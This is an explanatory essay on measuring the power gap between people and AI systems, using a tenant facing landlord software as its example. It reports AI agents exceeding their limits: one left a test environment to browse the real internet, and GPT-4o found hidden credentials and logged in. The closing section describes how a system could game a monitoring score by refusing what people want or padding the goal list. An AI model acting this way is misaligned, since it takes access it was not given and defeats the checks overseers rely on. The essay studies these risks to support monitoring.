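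Using separate lists for people and AI systems means comparing counts of different kinds of things. A single list drawn from people's lives is better for tracking how AI systems affect people, because log formats matter to Ana only if they change what she can get. But such a list leaves out powers that nobody thought of, and an advanced system's advantage may be largest there.

When one party acts faster than the other, the gap also depends on whether the analyst allows them equal attempts or equal time. Suppose Ana and a software agent each want to be able to attain four goals, and each application for a goal has a 10% chance of success. Ana can apply once a week and the agent once a minute. If the analyst allows each three applications per goal, both have a 27% chance of attaining any given goal and there is no gap. If the analyst allows each three weeks, Ana's chance is still 27%, but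 the agent can apply 30,240 times and is practically certain to succeed. With ζ = 2, she then scores −1.8 bits and the agent scores 2, a gap of 3.8 bits.

Equal time is the more sensible choice, since Ana has to live with a cold flat for days, however many steps a computer takes in that time. But this calculation treats every application as independent of the ones before. An office that refused a request for a reason will probably refuse it again, and then speed helps much less.

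The analyst should also set the same discount per day for the person and the AI system, because using the same discount per step would make the faster agent look powerless. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step and Ana acts once a day, a goal that takes her a week keeps 93% of its value. For an agent that acts once a minute, a week is 10,080 steps, so a goal that takes a week keeps only about 10⁻⁴⁴ of its value.

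It is also unclear where an AI system ends. Suppose a separate copy of the software handles each of 100 flats. Each copy can select any of four outcomes, which is 2 bits. Together, the copies can select any of 4¹⁰⁰ combinations of outcomes across the building, which is 200 bits. If the software follows the landlord's instructions, the landlord has those 200 bits. If Ana uses another AI system to write a winning appeal, that system's skill raises her score.

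Ana's 0 bits look far worse beside 200 than beside 2, but a human clerk who could decide every case in the building would also have 200. It makes more sense to compare one tenant with one copy, or all the tenants with all the copies. Heitzig and Potham note that an analyst could score a group by the goals its members can attain together. A hundred tenants who withhold their rent may win a repair that none of them could get alone.

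Whether to count the copies as one agent resembles a problem in political philosophy. A professor's students could drive the professor out of the room if they all acted at once, but few people would say that they have the professor in their power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Philip Pettit and Christian List ask whether a crowd has the shared beliefs and intentions of a group agent, while Frank Lovett asks whether its members have solved how to coordinate or are about to. Copies of one model that follow one policy seem much closer to meeting these conditions than a class of students does, so an analyst should have a reason for counting them separately.

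Finally, each score depends on an assumption about the other party. Suppose the landlord changes the system's policy so that it grants every request, although it could still select any outcome. Ana has 2 bits because she gets whichever of the four outcomes she asks for. The system also has 2 bits because it could bring about any of them. The gap is zero, but only Ana's 2 bits depend on the other party's cooperation. If she wanted a repair and the system decided to end her lease, her lease would end.

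### Capabilities, or only attainable goals?

Even if Ana and the system share a list of goals, they may not both have capabilities in Sen's sense. According to David Crocker's summary of Sen's idea, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, someone has a capability for something if it is a real possibility for her, it depends on her powers, and no external circumstances prevent it. If these conditions are taken literally, tenancy software meets them for ending a lease.

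But Sen developed the approach to judge how well people's lives go, and Nussbaum ties it to a dignified human life. Ending a lease doesn't make tenancy software's life go better, because there is no reason to think the software has a life that can go well or badly. The approach may not be limited to humans, since philosophers have also applied it to animals, but animals do have lives that can go well or badly.

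Capabilities also involve choice. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagines someone whom others send to a desirable holiday resort once a year. In a trivial sense she can go there, but she can't decide whether to go. Similarly, software that always carries out one fixed policy could choose another outcome only in the sense that somebody could have programmed it differently.

The shared scale measures attainable goals. Ana's are evidence of her capabilities, while the system's show what it, or whoever controls it, could do to her. These goals are enough to measure a power gap, but an analyst can't conclude from the gap that the system is better off than Ana.

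### Bits, ratios and shortfalls

An analyst who has both scores can subtract them in bits, divide one number of attainable goals by the other, or calculate the percentage by which the person falls short of the system, as the index for women in agriculture does with wives and husbands. The difference in bits and the ratio always rank two gaps in the same order, because each extra bit doubles the ratio. The percentage shortfall can rank them differently if the analyst calculates it from bits instead of goals.

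| Attainable goals (person, system) | Difference | Ratio | Shortfall in goals | Shortfall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 2 bits | 4 | 75% | 67% |
| 64, 512 | 3 bits | 8 | 87.5% | 33% |

A person with 64 options is further behind the system than a person with 2 options in every column except the shortfall in bits, which is half as large for the person with 64.

The measures can also disagree when they are averaged over several people. In one building, both tenants have a quarter as many attainable goals as the system. In another, one tenant has as many as the system and the other has an eighth as many. The average ratio is 4 in the first building and 4.5 in the second, so the second looks worse. But the average difference is 2 bits in the first and 1.5 in the second, and the average shortfall in goals is 75% in the first and 44% in the second, so the first looks worse by both of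 these measures. A few people who are very far behind raise the average ratio much more than the other two averages.

As AI systems improve, the shortfall also stops being informative. If Ana can attain one goal while the number the system can attain rises from 4 to 64 to 1,024, the difference rises from 2 bits to 6 to 10. The shortfall in goals rises from 75% to 98% to 99.9%, after which it can barely rise further. The difference in bits is therefore the best of the three for tracking a gap over time, as long as the analyst publishes both scores with it so that readers can tell whether a gap widened because the system gained or because Ana lost.

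Padding the list distorts all three, as it did the deprivation index. If we add 12 goals that everybody can attain, Ana can attain 13 and the system 16, so the gap shrinks from 2 bits to 0.3.

### Is it enough that people keep their options?

A wide gap may be harmless, and can even benefit the person with less power. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) describes a man who cannot walk and a woman who is free to go to medical school. If she becomes a surgeon and operates on him successfully, her freedom gives him options he never had. Bervoets also imagines a country that permits only traditional medicine. When it allows doctors to practise modern medicine too, only the doctors gain new choices, but their patients may live longer and healthier lives.

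On this view, what matters is that people keep or gain options. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether an AI system's gains are a problem if people gain as well. They also suggest a rule that fits this view, under which an AI system could pursue some other aim, such as helping its current user, but take only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. The rule doesn't limit the system's own power.

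Closing the power gap wouldn't guarantee safety either. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law. They have equal power, but either could kill the other at any moment.

The main weakness of relying on a minimum is that somebody has to set it. Nussbaum justifies her list of central capabilities partly by people's desires, but counts only informed ones. The philosopher Alison Jaggar objects that those in power then have the "final authority" to judge what other people say, and that nothing in the method encourages them to examine their own judgement. Jaggar would rather base the list on open discussion, though she doesn't reject capabilities themselves.

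Her objection applies especially when one party is much more powerful than the other. Suppose a landlord's software sorts tenants' complaints into reasonable and unreasonable ones, and the landlord announces that the building meets every reasonable need. The tenants have a guaranteed minimum, but the landlord can lower it whenever the software reclassifies a complaint as unreasonable. The relative disempowerment that worries Kulveit and colleagues could do similar damage, because people who are comfortable today may have lost the influence they would need to defend that comfort later.

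### Power that nobody uses

Republican philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, object to a kind of power that does no visible harm to the people under it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies their ideas to AI, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other can make. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

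Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. Pettit thinks the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the worker speaks only with the employer's permission. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) describes freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". The political theorist Steven Lukes also treats power as an ability that its holder may never use, though he connects domination with people's basic interests.

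Pettit thinks people have enough security if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which doesn't require them to be equally powerful. A rich neighbour doesn't threaten this if laws or social norms reliably keep her from using her wealth against others. Pettit links this test to the relational egalitarianism of Elizabeth Anderson, who cares more about whether people can relate to one another as equals than whether they have equal shares of anything. As the parties around a person become more powerful, she may need more to relate to them as an equal, so a fixed minimum could become too low.

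Niko Kolodny goes further and argues that having less power than others can itself make a person their inferior. The gap itself would then be grounds for complaint. But Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can be related in this way, and considers it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body. The landlord could be Ana's superior in this sense, but the landlord's software presumably couldn't. The theory that objects most directly to unequal power therefore gives little support for comparing people with machines.

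Philosophers also disagree about whether software can dominate anyone. Pettit and Lovett think only agents can, and Pettit adds that the agent must know it has power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes workplaces where algorithms assign work and cut the paid hours of people who miss their targets, and those people usually cannot contest the decision. Some theorists would say the system dominates the workers, and others that the employer dominates them through the system. Ana could lose the same amount either way, though the answer affects whom she should blame.

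### Ranking games instead of menus

A set of options doesn't show who could take them away, so some economists compare *game forms*. A game form lists the actions open to each party and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not the parties' preferences.

Bervoets adds the preferences of the one person whose freedom is in question and considers two rules. *Max* ranks game forms by the best outcome the person could get if everyone else acted as he wanted. *MaxMin* ranks them by the best outcome he can guarantee whatever the others do.

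In one of Bervoets's examples, a non-smoker has only one place to eat, which either bans smoking or has a smoking area. He is glad to see other people smoke a little, but he can't enjoy his meal if they smoke a lot. Max ranks the restaurant with the smoking area higher, because the others might smoke in moderation. MaxMin ranks the one with the ban higher, because nobody can spoil his meal there. Bervoets finds MaxMin easier to defend but thinks both rules are crude, since each depends on only one outcome.

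*An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) leaves preferences out. For each action a person could take, the *CardMin* rule counts the outcomes that the other parties could still produce. It then ranks game forms by the lowest of these counts, with fewer being better. Each of Ana's requests leaves one possible outcome if the office is obliged to grant it, but four if the office is willing and not obliged, the same number as if it planned to ignore her.

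CardMin distinguishes a right from a favour, but it also gives the best possible count, one, to an office that can produce only one outcome whatever Ana asks for. She can predict that outcome perfectly but can't affect it. *A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* avoids this problem by considering which outcomes a person can actively bring about and which she can actively prevent. Ana can do both for all four outcomes with an obliged office, but neither for any outcome with an office that always selects the same one.

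The measure in Rommeswinkel's *Measuring Freedom in Games* (2021) takes account of how people are likely to behave. It is the mutual information between a player's strategies and the outcomes that player gets, and is closely related to effective empowerment. Rommeswinkel applies it to the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. By law, no passenger had to give up a seat to another, but drivers often made black passengers do so, and those who refused faced arrest and economic punishment. Only a handful of women ever refused. A measure based on behaviour can reflect this, whereas by a count of possible actions, Rosa Parks was free to give up her seat or keep it.

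The measure can also detect a threat that nobody carries out. If a passenger is so afraid of being turned away that she always walks to work, her strategy carries no information and she scores zero, even if no driver has ever refused her. But the measure can't detect a power to refuse that nobody fears. If Ana trusts the AI system and asks for each outcome equally often, she scores the full 2 bits whether the system has to grant her requests or just happens to.

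### What Ana holds at the system's discretion

An analyst can detect this power by calculating Ana's individual power twice, once under the system's actual policy and once under the worst policy open to it:

power held at discretion = I(actual policy) − I(worst policy)

Suppose the system grants every request but could return to choosing the same outcome whatever she asks for. She has 2 bits under the actual policy and 0 under the worst policy the system could adopt, so she holds 2 bits at the system's discretion. This subtraction illustrates the republican idea but is not an established index. The table applies it to some variations, again with ζ = 2 and no discount for delay.

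| The system's position | Actual | Worst | At discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants every request and has to | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Grants every request but could ignore them all | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Grants every request but has to grant only repairs and settlements | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Grants every request, and a tribunal would overturn half of any refusals | 2 bits | 0.8 bits | 1.2 bits |
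| Always selects the same outcome and can't do otherwise | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Ana gets everything she asks for in every row except the last, so her experience and her actual score are the same in all of those rows. The tribunal is an example of what *Digital Domination*, following Pettit, calls "antipower", a power that people hold over those who govern their lives. The tribunal raises her worst score even if she never has to use it.

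The amount at discretion isn't enough by itself because, in the last row, Ana holds nothing at the system's discretion only because she has nothing left to lose. Lovett once argued that publicly known and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even when they favour the powerful, and accepted that a regime like apartheid might stop dominating people under such rules while still oppressing them. Rigid software could be oppressive in the same way. The worst-case score is more useful because it measures what Ana has securely.

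Ana's score of 0 under the worst policy depends on limits on what the system can do. If it could select outcomes at random, Heitzig and Potham's formula would give her −2 bits. If it could always deliver something other than what she asked for, she would have no attainable goals and no finite score. Their coverage requirement prevents both results by keeping her score at 0 or above.

Deciding which policies are open to the system is harder. If everything physically possible counts, almost everyone is at the mercy of almost everyone else. Critics of Pettit point out that even a devoted carer could throw a patient down the stairs. One reply is to count only what a person could do without risking punishment by the law or other people. To apply this to Ana's case, the analyst would have to find out who can change the system's policy, how quickly, and whether anyone could reverse or penalise the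 change.

Pettit thinks that self-restraint reduces domination only if it is as disabling as a deep-seated neurosis, so good intentions are not enough. Training might conceivably give an AI system an inhibition that strong. But if the landlord can retrain or replace the system overnight, Ana still holds her 2 bits at the landlord's discretion.

The subtraction also ignores how likely the worst policy is. The political scientist Ian Shapiro describes a bully who could beat up any of the smaller children in a playground but is known to attack only the black ones. All the smaller children have the same worst case, but only the black children have reason to expect it. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system that plans could assume a small chance at each step that it will break down or turn against human power, which would discourage it from making people depend on it too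 much. Small chances add up, since a 1% monthly risk becomes a 45% risk over five years.

Neither score accounts for whether Ana could easily move to an equally good flat, in which case the system would have little hold over her. The scores also leave out how the people who handle her repairs regard her. They might make every repair she asks for without thinking her complaints deserve an answer. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke regards this kind of unequal standing as central to domination.

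The gap between people and AI systems matters here because it affects how well the safeguards work. The tribunal protects Ana only if its members can work out what the system did and make the landlord comply. If AI systems become much better at defending refusals than tribunals are at judging them, the tribunal will overturn fewer than half of the refusals. Ana's worst-case score will then fall, even though the law is the same and the system still grants everything she asks for.

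## Can any of this be measured in deployed systems?

We know how often the tribunal overturns refusals because we wrote the example. In a real building, an analyst would have the office's logs, if the landlord shared them, and perhaps the results of some test requests. The analyst would need separate estimates for the AI system and the tenants. Researchers have made some progress on both, but with different methods and in different settings.

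### What an AI agent influences

Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment for language-model agents, which read text, choose an action such as clicking a link, and then read the result. This is difficult with text because a program that counts distinct strings would treat "The lease ended in May" and "The tenancy finished in May" as two states, although they describe the same one.

Their method, called EELMA, starts with records of an agent's actions and observations. From each record it draws an observation, the action that followed, and another observation a random number of steps later. A pretrained language model converts these texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Neural networks then learn to pick the true later observation from a batch that also includes observations from other records. As in Myers and colleagues' method, they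 do this with and without the action as input, and the difference shows how much the action influenced the future.

Song and colleagues checked the estimates against exact values, which they could compute in small grid worlds and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlation between estimated and exact values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the observations in the grid, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for direct counting.

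The estimate depends on the agent's skill as well as its position. When the researchers stopped telling agents to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment in one grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the same moves were available. Agents also fell further short of the maximum the game allowed in harder versions of the games.

The team then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. This relationship did not appear on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because agents had to reason about prices as well as find the right pages. The correlation across all four sites pooled together was only 0.39, so the estimate seems much more useful for comparing agents on one site than across sites.

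An agent can also get a high influence score without making progress on its task. On a copy of the forum Reddit, the model Qwen2.5 left the simulation in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its score but didn't help with its task. In a customer-service test for a shop, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the varied error messages counted as influence. Like Ana's account settings, these messages depended on the agent's actions but were no use for the task.

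The result most relevant to tracking power comes from Song and colleagues, who removed the automatic login from a shop's administration pages and put the login details on a hidden page. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate can. Logging in earned no reward, so a test of task success wouldn't have singled it out. An operator might use a score like this to notice when an agent gains access nobody meant to give it.

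The models in these tests are well behind current ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also leaves out indirect influence on what other people believe and decide. This omission is serious for a system whose main power might be persuading officials.

### Would a skill test do as well?

Testers of AI systems could see these correlations as a reason not to measure empowerment. If empowerment mostly rises and falls with task reward, an ordinary benchmark ranks the agents in much the same order. Where the two disagree, the benchmark often looks like the better guide, because an empowerment score can give agents credit for made-up commands.

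This is a good argument about the AI side of the gap. EELMA adds only about 5% to the cost of running the agents on WebArena, and it works where nobody has written a test. But the benchmark is probably enough to show which of two agents is more effective at known tasks.

However, the correlation is between an agent's influence and its own success, so it does not show what other people can still do. If a test checked whether Ana's AI system reliably carries out the landlord's instructions, the system would get full marks whether the landlord told it to grant every request or to ignore them all. In the bystander experiments, assistants that could freeze the bystander disempowered her far more often under one objective than under another, although their abilities were the same.

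In the long run, the most skilled AI systems could well end up making the decisions, which would give them power over people. This is a prediction about what people will be able to do, so checking it requires measuring what people can do.

### What conversations show about people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure the human side of the power gap from real use. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, when they wrote it, and their two co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

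This definition concerns how someone acts within her circumstances, not how many options those circumstances give her. Sharma and colleagues accept that a prisoner could be empowered in this sense. Ana in stage two could be too, because she knows what she wants, knows that the office ignores her, and acts accordingly, even though she still can't get her heating repaired. But the definition does cover a loss that a list of options could miss. If a chatbot convinces a tenant that her lease forbids repairs, she won't request one, even though the office would grant it.

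A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, and for ones in which the user handed the AI moral judgements, or decisions or actions that depend on the user's values. Examples include an assistant confirming a user's belief that government agents are following him, or writing every message in a courtship.

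They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

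| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with her values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

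Sharma and colleagues note that even the lowest rates matter at scale. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% amounts to 76,000 conversations a day.

To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain all of the increase. But people who leave ratings aren't typical users. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

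A more basic obstacle to measuring the power gap from conversation logs is that the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone followed the advice or later regretted it. They found no signs that users had adopted values that weren't their own, but a user who had might never notice. Logs also cover only people who use the assistant, so if a landlord uses Claude to draft refusals, Ana isn't in the data. The screening step even removed users with malicious aims, who may be the most likely to use an assistant to take options away from others. Sharma and colleagues leave both harm to third parties and the narrowing of people's options to future work.

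### A score from two rates

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a way to get closer to measuring people's options from logs. Their chain of inequalities gives a lower bound on goal revelation, but that bound depends on how a person would act if she had goals she may not have, which logs don't record. Their second lower bound, the *satisfaction floor*, avoids this problem and also allows goals to overlap.

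It needs a list of *N* goals and two averages. *P* is how often people get the goal they are pursuing within some fixed period. *K* is the average number of goals on the list that come true in that period, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. *K*/*N* is therefore the chance that a goal picked at random from the list comes true. Writing *q* for *K*/*N*, they prove that

goal revelation ≥ *P* log₂(*P*/*q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *q*)).

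To see why, imagine a pile of cards, each with one person's goal on the front and what happened to her on the back. Goal revelation measures how different this pile is from one that pairs the fronts and backs at random. Now replace each card in both piles with a "yes" or "no" for whether the events on the back satisfy the goal on the front. The share of yeses is *P* in the real pile and *q* in the random one. Throwing away detail can't make two piles easier to tell apart, so the difference between the two shares, measured in bits, can't exceed goal revelation.

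Suppose the tenants' association lists 16 goals, and a tenant sees two of them come true in an average month. Then *q* is 2/16, or 1/8. The floor for different success rates is:

| How often tenants get what they pursue | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.28 bits |
| 40% | 0.34 bits |
| 12.5% (the chance rate) | 0 bits |
| 0% | 0.19 bits |

The odd-looking result in the last row follows from the definition of goal revelation. If tenants never get what they want, an observer can rule out every goal that came true, and so learns something about what they wanted. An analyst must therefore check that *P* is above *q* before treating a higher floor as good news. Because the floor is only a lower bound, a fall from 1.28 to 0.34 bits means that the evidence now guarantees less goal revelation, but goal revelation itself may not have fallen.

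Unlike a plain success rate, the floor compares tenants' success with chance. Suppose tenants still get what they pursue 70% of the time, but half the goals on the list now come true for everyone anyway. The floor drops to 0.12 bits. These tenants may be living very well, but the outcome depends much less on what they want. For Ana's office, if tenants want the four outcomes equally often, the floor is correctly 2 bits with the clerk and 0 with the AI system. The account settings don't affect it. An analyst should still publish *P*, *K* and *N* with the floor, since most readers will find them easier to interpret.

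The calculation is simple, but the labels are harder to get. Somebody has to divide the log into periods and record which of the *N* goals came true in each period and which goal the person was pursuing. A program can often record which goals came true, since an office's records show whether it ended a lease, but recording which goal someone was pursuing requires knowing what they wanted. The formula also counts all goals equally, so if most tenants want repairs, the analyst has to calculate the rates for each goal separately and then average them.

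AI companies already produce labels that resemble these. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude to judge from anonymised transcripts how much autonomy people gave it and whether it succeeded at the task, for the January edition of its *Economic Index*. A success label is close to what *P* requires, though here Claude is grading its own work. An independent grader would be better, but it would still have to infer the person's goal from her request. A tenant who has learned that the office handles only repairs will ask for a repair, get one, and be counted as a success, even if she wanted to end her lease. The log also excludes people who have given up asking.

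### Surveys and work handed over

Surveys can reach people who leave no logs. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its June *Economic Index* that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It also raises the question of how people see their opportunities changing.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) asked about this on a much larger scale in its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), interviewing about 1,000 people, mostly by phone, in each of 21 countries that together represent 63% of the world's population. About a fifth of respondents had recently used AI for education, health or work. In all but the most developed countries, about two-thirds expected to do so within a year. UNDP used the results in *A matter of choice* (2025), that year's *Human Development Report*, which describes human development in terms of the choices people have and can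 realise.

Survey respondents also reported how much control they felt they had over their lives and how much they expected to have as AI spread. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did. This is one of the few large data sets on how people themselves see something like the power gap. But their expectations could change after a frightening news story or a good experience with a chatbot, even if what people can do stays the same. Their answers may also reflect what they have become used to.

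Other answers from the survey are even less direct measures of power. Euronews (2025) reports that 64% of respondents were confident that AI would make them more productive at work, and that only 13% feared it could lead to job losses. Being more productive would not necessarily give workers more power, because they could also become easier to replace.

Other evidence shows how much work people hand over to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of about 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 programming sessions, in which people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

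The shift has gone further inside Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work.

Delegation figures like these resemble the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues ask for. They are a proxy for how much would change if the AI systems behaved differently, but a poor proxy for what people have lost, because handing over work can increase a person's power. A manager with a large staff delegates nearly everything, and she is powerful as long as she can check the work, reverse it and replace whoever did it. If Anthropic's researchers could do all of this for Claude's 26%, that share would mainly show that they have a very productive assistant, but it would be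 a real transfer of power if they could no longer follow the work.

Occupational figures have a similar gap. Anthropic estimates that if the tasks it sees Claude performing disappeared from people's jobs, property managers would do less bookkeeping and more contract negotiation. It counts this shift as a gain in skill, but the estimate doesn't cover the tenants they negotiate with.

### Has anyone scored both sides?

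No published study seems to have scored an AI system and the people it affects on the same measure in a real setting. The grid-world experiments of Harris and simonsdsuo made this comparison in simulation. The index for women in agriculture compares real people with each other, not with AI systems.

Anthropic's research figures may come closest. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports them alongside measures of how well people can oversee and intervene in what Anthropic's AI agents do. Both sets of figures concern the same workplace, and together they could show whether human control is keeping up with delegation. But a share of research and a measure of oversight have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. The people involved are also Anthropic's own staff, who have far more control over Claude than most people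 it affects.

Combining the methods above wouldn't solve this. An analyst with a customer-service log could run EELMA on the agent's actions and calculate the satisfaction floor for the customers. Both results would be in bits, but the difference between them would have no clear meaning, because EELMA would estimate how much the agent's actions affect future text, while the satisfaction floor would be a lower bound on how much events reveal about customers' goals.

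Using current methods, a small audit could do better by testing both sides against one list of goals. Auditors could send the office test requests for each goal and record how often they succeed. They could then instruct a copy of the AI system to bring about each goal in an isolated test environment, and record its success rate too. This would give attainment probabilities for both parties, which are all the formula for individual power requires. The auditors would need the landlord's cooperation to test the copy, and professional testers may be better at filling in forms than real tenants.

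### When the measure becomes a target

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the satisfaction floor as a monitor, not a training signal, because rewarding a system based on a measurement makes that measurement unreliable. This restriction would matter if an audit like this worked, because somebody would probably then suggest training AI systems to score well on it.

In the example with 16 goals, a system could raise the floor by taking away things that tenants get without asking. If the average number of goals that come true falls from two to one while the success rate stays at 70%, the floor rises from 1.28 to 1.95 bits, although tenants get less. In the most extreme case, the system works out what each tenant wants, refuses that one thing and grants the other 15. The success rate is then zero, but the floor reaches its maximum of 4 bits, because an observer can identify each tenant's goal as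 the only one that didn't come true. A system could learn to do this without understanding the formula, since training by trial and error reinforces whatever raises the score.

Requiring the success rate to stay above chance would rule out the extreme case, but the system could still manipulate the goal family. Suppose tenants succeed 40% of the time, for a floor of 0.34 bits. The system then gets 16 trivial goals added to the list, such as changing the colour of the account page, and tenants attain these whenever they try. With all goals weighted equally, the average success rate rises to 70%. If two goals still come true in an average month, the chance rate halves to 1/16, and the floor rises to 1.95 bits even though the original 16 goals are as hard to attain as before. Individual power has the same weakness, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are studying it and a possible repair in a separate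 manuscript.

A system that talks to people could also change what they pursue without altering the list. If it steers tenants towards requests it can easily grant, the success rate rises while every label remains accurate. This would be hard to distinguish from good advice, which also steers people away from hopeless requests.

User approval is already a training target, and approval ratings give some idea of the risk. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users approved less often than average when they had visibly acted against their own values, perhaps because many of these conversations included regret. Training on immediate approval could therefore encourage potentially disempowering conversations before users have a chance to regret them.

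The researchers tested this concern with a *preference model*, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model's scores to select among them. Disempowering answers were about as common when the selection was made from more answers. So this preference model's scores didn't reflect users' apparent preference for such answers, but they didn't counteract it either.

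Keeping a measure out of training removes only some of the pressure to game it. If a regulator fined landlords whose buildings had a low satisfaction floor, a landlord could redesign the request form to accept only requests the office already grants. An auditor could make this harder by choosing the goals with the tenants, keeping some test requests secret, and asking people who stopped using the form what they would have requested.
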